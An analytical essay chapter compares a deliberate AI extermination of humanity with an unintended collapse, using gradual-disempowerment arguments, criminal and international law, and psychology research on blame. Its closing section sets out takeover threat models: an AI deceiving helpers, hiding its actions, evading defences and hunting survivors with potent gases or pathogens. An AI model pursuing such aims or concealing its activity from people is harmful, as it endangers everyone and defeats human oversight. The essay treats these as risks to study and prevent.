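In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how AI could end humanity gradually, without anyone intending it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. A café sells coffee to people who have wages to spend, and they have wages because employers need their work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even dictators have to keep some of the population reasonably content. Harmful ideologies, too, have usually needed enough living people to spread them.

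AI could end this dependence through a series of sensible decisions:

- **Work.** Firms that insist on human decision-makers lose business to firms that leave the decisions to AI. People stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes AI still more necessary.
- **Government.** A state that lives on taxes from AI profits comes to resemble an oil state, which can afford to pay less attention to its citizens. Automated security forces also remove the officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.
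- **Culture.** AI systems produce and spread more of the stories and ideas that people live by. An ideology that harms people can then survive without many human followers.

Trying to solve one of these problems can make another worse. If the government pays everyone an income out of AI profits, people can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them.

In the milder outcome, people remain wealthy but lose their influence. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford to live, much as in case 3. Kulveit and colleagues think that this could plausibly lead to extinction. It could happen with each system doing exactly what its owner asked, without a plot or a seizure of power by AI. They add that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for preventing it.

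Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover, from accumulative ones. Decisive catastrophes are abrupt and large-scale. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms, which weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this second kind to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

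Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design deadlier diseases, and constant surveillance has destroyed people's trust in their governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to manage. The institutions in her example finally break down, whereas those in *Gradual Disempowerment* may keep working very efficiently for something other than people.

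*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies a gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, which puts it close to the last of Jamieson's bicycle cases. An employer who replaces her accountants with AI to keep her firm in business makes no measurable difference to humanity's future, but a government that sets the rules for thousands of employers does. Governments and AI companies would also find it hard to plead ignorance later, because this warning has been in print since January 2025. The developers would be only some of the people responsible, whatever we say about their excuses.

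Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that either scenario would happen as described. He objects that in both, each harm feeds the next and people offer little resistance. Real societies notice what is happening, argue about it, organize and sometimes change course. People also respond to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before such AI exists.

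Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues give much more attention to what would speed the process up than to what would slow it down. They do consider resistance, but they expect it to weaken. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and governments could use AI to stop protests before they spread. If human labour loses its value, people lose some of the means of resistance that Jedlička is counting on, because a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. People would therefore have the best chance of changing course early.

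Resistance could also lead to deliberate killing in an ending that nobody planned, as when the machines kill the violent protesters in Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional story. An ecological collapse could turn deliberate too, if a government starved its rivals. If we know only that machines or exhausted soil ended humanity, we don't yet know whether anyone or anything meant it to happen, or whether anyone was to blame.

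## How criminal law would classify the two endings

Courts often have to decide what a killer wanted, knew or should have known, and they punish the same death very differently depending on the answer. Criminal law is therefore a well-tested way of grading killings by the killer's state of mind, although lawmakers designed it for much smaller crimes than ending humanity.

### Four states of mind

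The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute completed in 1962 as a guide for US states, recognizes four guilty states of mind. Suppose a builder demolishes an old warehouse and kills a man who was sleeping inside.

- **Purpose.** The builder wanted the man dead.
- **Knowledge.** The builder wanted only to clear the site, but knew that the man was inside and was practically certain to die.
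- **Recklessness.** The builder knew that people often slept there and didn't bother to check.
- **Negligence.** It never occurred to the builder that anyone might be inside, although a careful person would have noticed the bedding by the window.

Under the code, the first two killings are murder, the third is manslaughter and the fourth is negligent homicide. A reckless killing also counts as murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. If even a careful builder would have missed the sleeping man, there is no crime.

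The code puts deaths the killer wanted in the same category as deaths the killer only knew would happen, so moving from case 1 to case 2 would not reduce the charge. But no court can try the machines under present law, and the people behind them may have had a quite different state of mind. For example, an engineer who meant well but took a risk could build machines that aim to kill everyone.

| Case | Human conduct | State of mind | Homicide charge |
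|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An engineer orders machines to get rid of humanity | Purpose | Murder |
| 1 | An engineer knows there is a serious risk that the machines will turn on people, and builds them anyway | Recklessness | Manslaughter or murder |
| 2 | An owner orders machines to take the farmland, knowing that everyone will starve | Knowledge | Murder |
| 3 | Legislators let machines outbid people for land | Depends on what they foresee | Anything from murder to no charge |
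| 4 | A ministry licenses wells after a survey shows that the water is running out | Recklessness, unless the need is great enough | Manslaughter or murder |
| 5 | A ministry never measures the water | Negligence, or no fault | Negligent homicide or no charge |

A farmer with one well would probably escape a homicide charge, whatever he knew. Prosecutors normally have to prove that the victim would have lived longer without the defendant's act, and nobody could prove that about one well among millions.

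### Transferred intent

A man who shoots at his brother, misses and kills a passer-by is guilty of murdering the passer-by, because the law transfers his intention from one victim to the other. Critch and Tsimerman rely on this doctrine to justify their broad use of "intentional". As they understand it, one intended murder that also kills a crowd as collateral damage is mass murder.

The doctrine of transferred intent works fairly well for someone who releases a plague to kill one rival and ends up killing everyone. But it transfers only the intention to kill a person. The killer may have murdered 8 billion people without intending to end humanity, just as a gunman who misses his target and kills a passer-by had nothing against the passer-by.

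Transferred intent is less help when other people act between the attack and the deaths. In the story about warring drone fleets, a country attacks a rival, and the rival's response kills many of the country's own people. A court would first have to decide whether the attacking government caused those deaths. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, a robotics company fighting several governments releases lethal germs all over the world and keeps the vaccine to bargain with. A prosecutor wouldn't need transferred intent there, because the company aimed the germs at people everywhere.

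### Genocide

The Rome Statute is the treaty that created a permanent court in The Hague to try individuals for the most serious international crimes. It defines genocide as killing or certain other acts committed with "intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national ..." (International Criminal Court, 2021).

Humanity contains groups of all these four kinds but is not one itself. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who sets out to kill every human being intends to kill every Dane and is therefore guilty of genocide against the Danes. The defence would reply that the Danes were killed for being human, not for being Danish. On the usual reading of "as such", the defence would probably win. Someone who exterminated one nation out of hatred would then be guilty of genocide, while someone who exterminated all nations without distinction would not.

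The people who wear out the soil in cases 4 and 5 don't intend to destroy anyone, so they don't commit genocide either. But a government that starved an ethnic minority during a collapse might well commit it, because the definition covers living conditions "calculated to bring about its physical destruction". So an unplanned collapse could include a clearer case of genocide than the deliberate extermination of humanity.

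The paper *International criminal law and the future of humanity* argues for a separate crime of omnicide, which it defines as the intentional destruction of humanity. It calls a specialized treaty urgent because new technologies could allow many governments and private groups to cause human extinction on their own. This crime would cover an engineer who ordered the extermination, but not one who only risked it. Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" to include unintentional killing as well.

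### Crimes against humanity

Victims of crimes against humanity don't have to belong to a particular nation, race or religion. The International Criminal Court's statute lists eleven kinds of act, including murder and extermination, that are crimes against humanity when committed as part of a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian ...". The accused must know about the attack. Extermination includes depriving people of food in a way "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population". A company director who used machines to ruin harvests because he wanted people dead would closely fit this description.

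However, to be a crime against humanity, the attack must also further the policy of a state or an organization. A lone programmer who did the same thing would have murdered 8 billion people but would not have committed a crime against humanity. An owner in case 2 could argue that taking fields isn't an attack on the people who eat what grows there, and in case 4 it is hard to find an attack.

*Criminalising Catastrophe* (Mehta, 2026) describes a plan by the International Union for Conservation of Nature and the American Branch of the International Law Association to make environmental destruction a twelfth crime against humanity, under a new treaty that would require states to prosecute these crimes at home. Mehta supports the aim but thinks the plan faces serious barriers because it builds on the Rome Statute. The requirement of an attack on civilians seems especially hard to apply to a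 slow collapse, since someone like a farmer who exhausts his own soil contributes to the collapse without attacking anybody.

### Whom the Court can convict

Unless a crime has its own rule, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge. Under the definition reproduced in Public.Law's *Mental element*, a person intends a consequence if he wants to bring it about or knows that it will follow "in the ordinary course of events". According to the Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021), which proposes a new environmental crime, most judges and commentators take the second condition to require awareness that the consequence is nearly certain.

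This rule covers purpose and knowledge but not recklessness, so it would not apply to an AI developer who accepted a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, or to a minister who accepted a 10 per cent chance of worldwide famine.

The Court can try only "natural persons" under the article reproduced in Public.Law's *Individual criminal responsibility*, so it could not try a machine, even one that met every philosophical test for being a murderer. It can't try companies either, although The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* notes that it can try their officers.

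The same article allows the Court to convict someone who commits a crime "through another person", even if that other person isn't criminally responsible. A machine isn't legally a person, but a prosecutor would hardly need this rule against a director who used machines to kill, because the director would have committed the crime himself, as if he had used a rifle. If the machines developed the aim of killing on their own and their makers had only been reckless, the Court would probably have nobody to convict.

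### Ecocide

The Court's prosecutor has adopted a policy of pursuing environmental damage through the existing crimes. As a campaigner told The Brussels Times, the most obvious thing this policy can't cover is reckless damage in peacetime. A crime of ecocide would cover such damage.

In 2021 a panel of twelve lawyers working for the Stop Ecocide Foundation defined ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" by someone who knows the acts are substantially likely to cause severe environmental damage that is also widespread or long-lasting. This is a test of recklessness, because the accused needs to know only that the damage is likely. The panel thought requiring near certainty would let off people who knew severe damage was highly likely.

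The panel added the words "unlawful or wanton" because useful projects such as housing and transport links can also do severe damage. An act is wanton if it is done with "reckless disregard for damage which would be clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits. If the ministry keeps licensing wells after reading the survey and the water goes to golf courses, a court could easily find the damage excessive. The ministry has a good defence if a city needs the water to survive, unless the licences were unlawful anyway.

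The definition includes omissions and acts that cause damage cumulatively. This helps the case against a ministry that signs 100,000 small licences, but the panel didn't explain whether prosecutors could add together the acts of strangers. The farmers would probably not be prosecuted.

Ecocide fits the extermination less well, because machines could kill everyone with an engineered disease and leave the forests and reefs healthier than before. Severe damage includes "grave impacts on human life", and damage to an entire species counts as widespread, so a prosecutor could argue that people are part of the biosphere and that killing them all damages it. But this would be an indirect way to prosecute mass killing.

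Lawyers also disagree about the definition. Gillett (2023), in *A Tale of Two Definitions*, says four elements need strengthening, including the word "wanton" and the focus on danger. Killean, Lentz and colleagues (2026), in *Ecocide Question*, discuss whether the crime is too broad or vague and whether it suits this court.

Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed the amendment in September 2024, and the Democratic Republic of Congo later supported it. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) records that Vanuatu presented its proposal at one meeting and a more detailed draft at the next, and that the group recommended only further meetings. Two-thirds of the Court's member states must vote to adopt the amendment, and states must then ratify it. It was too soon to expect that majority, according to The Brussels Times.

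The Court also faces US pressure to weaken its jurisdiction. Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (2026) warns of growing signs that members are preparing to change the statute to satisfy President Trump. The International Criminal Court's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) explains that members moved their latest meeting from New York to The Hague partly because US sanctions on Court officials could have limited participation.

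Some countries have their own ecocide laws. Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* reports that Belgium's ecocide law came into force on 1 September 2026, and that Mauritius introduced a crime of ecocide in April with a maximum sentence of ten years. Croatia and Argentina are considering similar laws.

### What governments owe one another

The International Court of Justice, a separate court that hears disputes between states, can't send anyone to prison. But its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change deals directly with harm that many countries cause together. Advisory opinions aren't binding, although governments and other courts take them seriously.

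The judges concluded unanimously that states must take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate. This duty comes from both customary international law and climate treaties. A state does wrong by breaching the duty, for example by failing to regulate private companies, and not simply by emitting greenhouse gases. The judges said that subsidizing fossil fuels or licensing exploration for them could be a breach.

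The judges also found that an injured state may hold each wrongdoing state responsible for its own breach, even though many states contribute to the harm. Scientists can estimate how much each country has emitted. Compensation is harder to win, because it requires a sufficiently direct and certain link between a state's breach and the damage. The judges thought this link would be harder to show than in a case of local pollution, but not impossible.

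This standard of care is close to negligence. A government could breach it without wanting or foreseeing a disaster if it failed to make checks it should have made, like the government in case 5 that never measured its water. The opinion doesn't cover AI. A lawyer could argue similarly about a government that let companies build dangerous AI systems without inspecting them, but would need to show that international law imposes such a duty of care outside environmental protection.

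### Postericide

In *Endangering Humanity*, McKinnon (2017) proposes a crime called postericide that could apply to both endings. She defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

In McKinnon's sense, humanity is near extinction when a process is at work that would wipe it out if it continued. She calls this process an extinction mechanism, and someone commits postericide by creating one or making an existing one worse. A small population isn't necessarily near extinction by this definition, because a few thousand people might be living in safety.

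Nobody has to die for the crime to be complete. McKinnon compares it to drunk driving, which is a crime even if the driver gets home without hitting anyone. The law sets the alcohol limit based on how often drivers above it kill people, and a prosecutor only has to prove that the driver was over the limit. She thinks international criminal law has no precedent for such a crime, but the ecocide panel cites several. In wartime, for example, launching an attack can be a crime if the attacker knows it will do clearly excessive damage to the environment, whether or not the damage follows.

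McKinnon bases the crime on the claim that near extinction would destroy people's security, by which she means lasting protection from dangers such as hunger, disease and violence. She doesn't base it on the value of future generations or of civilization, so an equivalence theorist could support the law as readily as someone who mourns the loss of 500 trillion future lives.

The definition applies equally to AI and the climate. Suppose an AI company trains a system that its own staff think could kill everyone, and a government expands coal mining after its scientists warn that this could bring down civilization. If both know the danger and have no good enough reason to create it, both are reckless, and the individuals who run them could face the same charge. McKinnon mentions AI as a possible danger, though both of her detailed examples concern the climate. She doesn't think ordinary people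 do wrong through their everyday emissions, so she would apply the law to those with far more influence.

In practice, the coal case might be easier to prove. McKinnon borrows a test from Henry Shue for when we should act on a danger without knowing its exact probability. The possible losses must be massive and the cost of prevention not excessive. We must also understand how the losses would come about and see that the conditions for them are building up. McKinnon puts AI among the dangers that are less well understood. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would give a prosecutor only a little more evidence than existed when she wrote.

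Her proposal faces several objections:

- **Sincere disbelief.** One of McKinnon's examples is a president who withdraws from the Paris climate agreement because he believes that climate change is a hoax. But she also says that reckless people are conscious of the danger they impose. A president who really believes in the hoax may be only negligent, and so may an AI developer who is certain that the technology is safe.
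- **Where to set the limit.** Governments can choose an alcohol limit because there have been many crashes, but there are no statistics on human extinctions. A law could instead forbid something specific, such as training certain kinds of AI system without an outside inspection. Prosecutors could prove that more easily, but lawmakers might forbid the wrong things.
- **No targeted group.** Larry May holds that international crimes must usually single out victims as members of a group smaller than humanity. McKinnon answers that this is a weak part of May's theory. She prefers Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman's view that widespread violations of basic rights are enough.
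- **Bad side effects.** McKinnon concedes that the new crime might weaken an already fragile system of international law. It might also lead rich and powerful people to hide what they are doing, which would make the danger worse.

### Trials that have to come first

Nobody could hold a trial after an extinction. A slow collapse might leave courts working for decades, but the ministers who licensed the wells could be dead before the last harvests failed. The threat of a later murder charge wouldn't deter an AI developer either, since the developer would die with everyone else if the gamble went wrong.

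Prosecutors would therefore have to act while everyone was still alive. They could charge people plotting an extermination with conspiracy or attempted murder. But those charges generally require an intention to kill, so a developer or minister who only risks everyone's lives would have to be charged with endangerment. The Model Penal Code has an offence for recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe with explosives, poison gas or other means that could do widespread harm. But it is only a misdemeanour, with the same one-year maximum sentence as recklessly putting one person in danger of death.

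## Testing the intuition that intended harm is worse

A reader may accept that the six cases involve the same deaths, suffering and lost future and still feel that case 1 is a worse event than case 6. That feeling may reflect something that a comparison of outcomes leaves out, or it may be a mistake that people also make about much smaller harms. Psychologists have tested for this mistake by describing the same harm to two groups and telling only one group that somebody caused it on purpose.

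### A pay cut and a dry river

The Princeton psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske reported several such studies in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013). In one, 80 people read about a profit-sharing company whose employees lost part of their pay after the chief executive made a bad investment. Some read that he had made an honest mistake, and others that he had wanted the loss because he thought it would make people work harder. The second group rated the harm 39 per cent higher on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

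In real life, an intended pay cut might well do more harm, because it hurts to find out that your employer has betrayed you. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Budgets and Biases* explains that the employees in the story knew nothing about the investment or the motive behind it. They had the same worries about debt and postponed the same family holidays in both versions.

Still, a scale from 0 to 100 has no correct answer, so some readers may have chosen a high number to show disapproval. Ames and Fiske therefore also used a task with a correct answer. They told 55 people about farmers whose river had dried up. In one version there had been too little rain, and in the other a landowner had diverted the water to ruin the farmers' crops. (Scientific American describes the first version as an accidental diversion.) The participants then saw costs in quick succession, such as $80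 for medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, and estimated the total.

The costs came to $2,862. On average, people who blamed the weather guessed $2,753, about 4 per cent too low, while people who blamed the landowner guessed $5,120, 79 per cent too high.

The gap remained when Ames and Fiske paid people to be accurate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that it also remained when they provided a separate space for punitive damages. Participants could have punished the landowner there without raising the total, but they still overestimated it.

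The blog post *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013) points out that people exaggerated the deliberate harm but did not underestimate the natural one. If they think about extinction the same way, they may judge fairly accurately how bad the volcano would be but overestimate how bad the machines would be. The overestimate could be large enough to affect a decision. The landowner's victims seemed to lose 1.86 times as much as the drought's victims, and a weight w of just over 1.5 was enough to favor the project to prevent extermination over the one to prevent a natural disaster.

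### The wish to blame

Ames and Fiske think that people who want to punish someone exaggerate the damage as they build a case against him. In some of the 2013 studies, they measured how much participants wanted to blame, condemn and punish the person who caused the harm. Statistically, this desire accounted for the whole effect of intention on the harm ratings. They couldn't run the same analysis on the river study, because nobody is to blame for a lack of rain.

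An analysis of this kind can't show by itself which came first. People who want to blame someone may exaggerate the harm, but people who think the harm was great may also be keener to blame. The 2013 studies also relied on what participants said about the culprit. Ames and Fiske (2015), in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, measured the desire to blame more directly, using methods from animal research that don't depend on self-report. In one experiment, people who had read about an intended harm were more likely to choose blaming, condemning and punishing over other appealing tasks. Another experiment measured how hard, how fast and how long people worked at blaming. These results are good evidence that intended harm makes people want to blame, but the evidence that wanting to blame makes them exaggerate the harm is less direct.

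A hostile act can also lead people to attribute more of a mind to its victim. Scientific American describes experiments by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania about Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Participants thought Ann was more conscious and more able to feel pain if a nurse had unplugged her food supply to make money than if the nurse had looked after her well. They also attributed more of a mind to her if the nurse had cut off the food on purpose than by accident. The researchers found a similar effect when they replaced Ann with a robot or a corpse.

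If people can imagine extra pain in a corpse, they can probably imagine it in 8 billion starving people. A reader who agrees that everyone suffers equally in cases 1 and 6 may still picture the machines' victims in more pain, and so may not be comparing matched cases.

### Judges, lawyers and other tests

The two main studies of 2013 had only 80 and 55 participants, so they need support from other research. Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, tested 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without legal training. Everyone read short stories in which one person harmed another, either deliberately or by accident. Both kinds of story included the same range of injuries and deaths. Participants then rated how wrong the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how severe the harm was, each on a scale from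 1 to 9.

All three groups rated intended harms as more severe. Baez and colleagues measured the effect of intention on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1, and found 0.51 for severity, 0.78 for wrongness and 0.87 for punishment. Intention had the largest effect on punishment, where it should matter under the law, but it also had a large effect on ratings of severity.

Gruesome descriptions made the untrained participants judge the acts more harshly, but had no significant effect on the judges and attorneys. This is relevant to extinction because a story about drones hunting survivors is usually more gruesome than one about soil erosion. The judges and attorneys also rated accidental harms as less severe than the untrained participants did, but rated intended harms as about equally severe, so intention made a bigger difference to their ratings.

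One weakness of the study is that participants had to judge how harmful the person's *action* was. Someone might reasonably call a murderer's action more harmful than a careless driver's while believing that the people they killed suffered equal harm. The river study avoids this problem because participants only had to add up costs.

*The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* reports another test, in which Black and White participants rated how harmful cultural appropriation was. The average rating was 4.49 when the person responsible had bad intentions, 2.99 in a control condition and 2.32 when the person meant well. Good intentions therefore seem to make a harm look smaller, just as bad ones make it look bigger. If so, people may be too forgiving of a collapse caused by a well-meant activity like growing food.

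None of these studies compares intended harm with harm that is only foreseen, which is the difference between cases 1 and 2. The nearest evidence is from *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, by Ziano, Wang and colleagues, which repeated a 2002 study by Royzman and Baron. It confirmed that people judge an act less harshly when the harm is a by-product than when the act causes it directly. The difference was just under half a standard deviation, both among 46 students in Hong Kong and among 314 Americans online, compared with 0.7 standard deviations in the original study. The participants were judging the morality of the act, and many philosophers would agree with their judgment, so this result doesn't show that they misjudged the size of the harm.

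### Who gets help after a disaster

The Association for Psychological Science's *Donate to Help?* describes research by Hanna Zagefka and colleagues, who found that people were more willing to donate after natural disasters than after disasters caused by humans. We might expect the opposite if intended harms seem worse. Participants read about a disaster with either a natural cause, such as a tsunami, or a human one, such as corrupt officials who had built substandard dams. They blamed the victims of natural disasters less and thought those victims were doing more to help themselves.

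By contrast, *Responsibility intent and donor behavior*, a commentary on research into giving, suggests that people are more willing to help when other people seem to have caused the suffering, because intended harms seem more painful and more deserving of compensation.

Both findings could be right if it matters whom people blame. An outside villain makes the victims look innocent, whereas corrupt officials may make the whole country look responsible for its own flood. The officials also didn't build bad dams to drown anyone, so Zagefka's human-caused disasters are more like case 4 than case 1.

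In case 4, many of the people who die have helped to wear out the soil. Someone who blames them may feel less sympathy for them than for the victims of hostile machines, although children die in both cases. Someone who blames humanity for building the machines might have little sympathy for either group. People could therefore both exaggerate the harm that machines do and care less about the victims of a collapse. Either bias would make the extermination seem worse than the collapse, even with the same number of deaths.

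### What people find bad about extinction

Extermination is also final, while a collapse leaves survivors. On the further-loss view, that is a good reason to think extermination is worse, but it doesn't seem to be how most people think. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted Parfit's comparison by asking people about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Schubert and colleagues then asked them which gap was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Anyone who chose the second gap counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

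Among the British participants who gave the expected ranking, only 23 per cent found extinction uniquely bad. Other groups answered the same question about a changed scenario:

| Scenario | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die (control group) | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
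| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants would have a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people in the control group were thinking mainly about the immediate death and suffering. When the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, participants had no deaths to distract them from the lost future. The evidence for this is weaker in the United States, where the 10-point difference between the sterilization and control groups could have been due to chance.

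Most people who say that a violent extermination would be worse than a collapse with survivors are probably reacting to the deaths, the violence or the hostility, rather than thinking of the 500 trillion people who might have lived. A slow decline through falling births is more like the sterilization scenario, and it might make people think more about the lost future than extermination does, even if the same future is lost.

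These answers don't show that the control group was wrong. An equivalence theorist would say that it was right and that the description of a very good future misled people. Participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but careful thinkers can disagree about whether the birth of happy people makes the world better.

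In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people about extinction without naming a cause. In two US samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 per cent said extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither.

About half of the participants assumed that extinction would be sudden and half that it would be gradual. Most pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and involved great suffering. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average considered even a painless one bad. Someone who pictures a sudden, painful end when asked about machines and a long, milder one when asked about the soil could rank the extermination as worse without caring about intention.

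The reasons they agreed with most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who die. The first two are losses beyond the deaths themselves, which seems to conflict with the control group's answers in 2019. Perhaps people readily agree that the future matters when a survey mentions it, but give it little weight when they compare death tolls.

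Changing people's minds about extinction may not change what they want governments to do. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's highest priority. Some participants first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered the median answer about extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but those participants did not give extinction significantly higher priority over problems such as health care and education. Similarly, someone who decided that they had exaggerated how bad extermination would be might still want to prevent it just as much.

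### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by showing that it comes from an unreliable source. A man who thinks his neighbor's dog is dangerous has less reason to think so once he learns that he got the idea from a nightmare. The argument about extermination goes like this:

1. People feel that the extermination is a worse event than an equally deadly collapse.
2. They feel this because intended harm makes them want to blame someone, and wanting to blame makes harm seem greater.
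3. The wish to blame is a poor guide to how much harm has been done.
4. So the feeling is not good evidence that the extermination is a worse event.

The river study supports the third step particularly well, since the landowner's malice led people to add up the same costs incorrectly. The second step is less secure, because the studies concern lost pay, ruined crops and individual victims. It also assumes that people see machines as something to blame. Someone who sees the machines as faulty equipment, like a lift with a snapped cable, may not want to blame them but may blame whoever built them.

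Ames and Fiske say policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murders and terrorist attacks, when some of the money might do more good against global warming or malnutrition. The same bias could draw attention towards murderous machines and away from failing soils. Whether it does depends on how large the two dangers are.

Exaggerating intended harm may be useful in ordinary life. Unlike a drought, a landowner who has diverted a river may decide to do it again, and people who overestimate the harm he did may take more care to stop him. Ames and Fiske suggest that the reaction to intention has to do with predicting and controlling other people. The habit would not be useful in this way after an extinction, because no one would be left to protect.

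### The reply

The best reply is that blame may be a response to a real moral difference, though not a difference in harm. Unlike a volcano, the machines in case 1 are trying to get rid of us. A person who feels outraged at them has noticed something true about them, and is wrong only to treat the outrage as a measure of the damage. On this reply, the debunking argument defeats the claim that the extermination is a worse event, but not the claims that the machines act wrongly or deserve blame, because blame is supposed to respond to wrongdoing.

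People can often separate their judgement of an act from their judgement of the person's character when researchers ask about each separately. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, describes a study in which participants thought badly of someone who wanted to kill one person to save others, even when they thought the killing was right. In another study, participants thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table carved with his own likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, although they thought neither request was wrong. Someone who says that the extermination is "worse" may therefore be expressing a sensible opinion about the machines' character in answer to a question about the event.

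Kupfer adds that people's view of someone's character can affect what they think was in that person's mind. This could make the reply less reliable in practice. A person who already dislikes AI companies may be quicker to conclude that a machine meant to kill when it had only malfunctioned, and would then blame it for hostility that wasn't there.

A bolder reply is that being wronged is itself a loss, as it may be for the wife who never learns of her husband's deceit. If so, the people who rated the intended pay cut as more harmful may have been partly right, even though the employees never learned of the motive. But this doesn't justify the answers about the river, because those participants had to add up a list of costs that didn't include the landowner's contempt for the farmers.

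The debunking argument also can't show that the two endings are equally bad, because it only removes one reason for thinking that they aren't. Sen's goal rights system could still give extra weight to the extermination, but its defenders couldn't justify that weight by appealing to how much worse the extermination feels.

### An experiment with the six cases

Researchers could test the intuition about extinction more directly by giving different people matched versions of cases 1 and 6. A scale from 0 to 100 would be a poor measure, because most people would probably rate any extinction near the top. If intention raised every rating by 39 per cent, the scale could not show the full increase for an unintended harm rated above 72.

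A better method would be to ask people to weigh deaths from one cause against deaths from another in smaller disasters, as with the two sinking boats. For example, a survey could ask how many deaths from a volcano would be as bad as one million deaths from hostile machines. An answer of 1.5 million would mean a w of 1.5.

The researchers could test the role of blame by letting half the participants sentence the machines, or the people who built them, before answering. If these participants' answers fell towards one million, that would suggest the extra weight came from an unsatisfied wish to punish. If their answers stayed at 1.5 million, the debunking argument would be weaker, although people in the river study kept exaggerating even after they had another way to punish.

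## Deciding which danger to work on first

Even if the extermination and the collapse would be equally bad, we can't prevent them in the same way. Intention may make 8 billion deaths more likely without making them any worse, because machines that intend to kill us could respond to our defences. An army can dig under a town's wall, march round it or bribe the man at the gate, whereas a town that builds a wall against a river only needs to know how high the water will rise.

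### How an adversary differs from a process

Unintended global warming would probably leave survivors, but warming that machines caused on purpose might not. Michael Vermeer, of the US research organization RAND, led a 2025 study of whether AI could kill every human being if it tried. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, even if AI sped it up, because people would move to places that were still habitable, perhaps at the poles. But industry can also make gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic people make every year, would leave people nowhere on Earth to live.

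Vermeer's team found something similar with disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. Machines might get closer to 100 per cent by releasing several pathogens at once worldwide. They would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, but unlike a natural plague, they could search for them. Remote islands, which are good places to survive a famine, are therefore much less safe from machines.

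An adversary can also respond to our defences. Suppose there are ten ways for everyone to die, and governments block nine of them. The risk from a process that was equally likely to take any of the ten falls by 90 per cent. But a machine that can see which nine are blocked will choose the tenth, so the risk from it may hardly fall. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that an AI safeguard can make one route safer, but that we have to examine the other routes before we say anything about the total risk.

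The people behind a collapse can adapt to regulation, even though the soil they exhaust can't. A company that profits from exhausting soil may look for gaps in the rules, and if a ministry stops the pumping in one valley, the company can buy land in the next. But these people adapt to make money and have no reason to hunt survivors. Some dangers from AI also involve no enemy whose next move we could try to predict. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence to machines that are only doing the work they were given.

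On the other hand, an adversary has weaknesses that a process lacks. Vermeer's team concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people, since it would have to finish the job after society had begun to collapse.

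The team thinks an AI's attempt to exterminate humanity would fail if the AI lacked any of these four requirements, so defenders have four chances to stop it. Gradual collapse can happen without an objective, helpers or secrecy, as when an aquifer runs dry.

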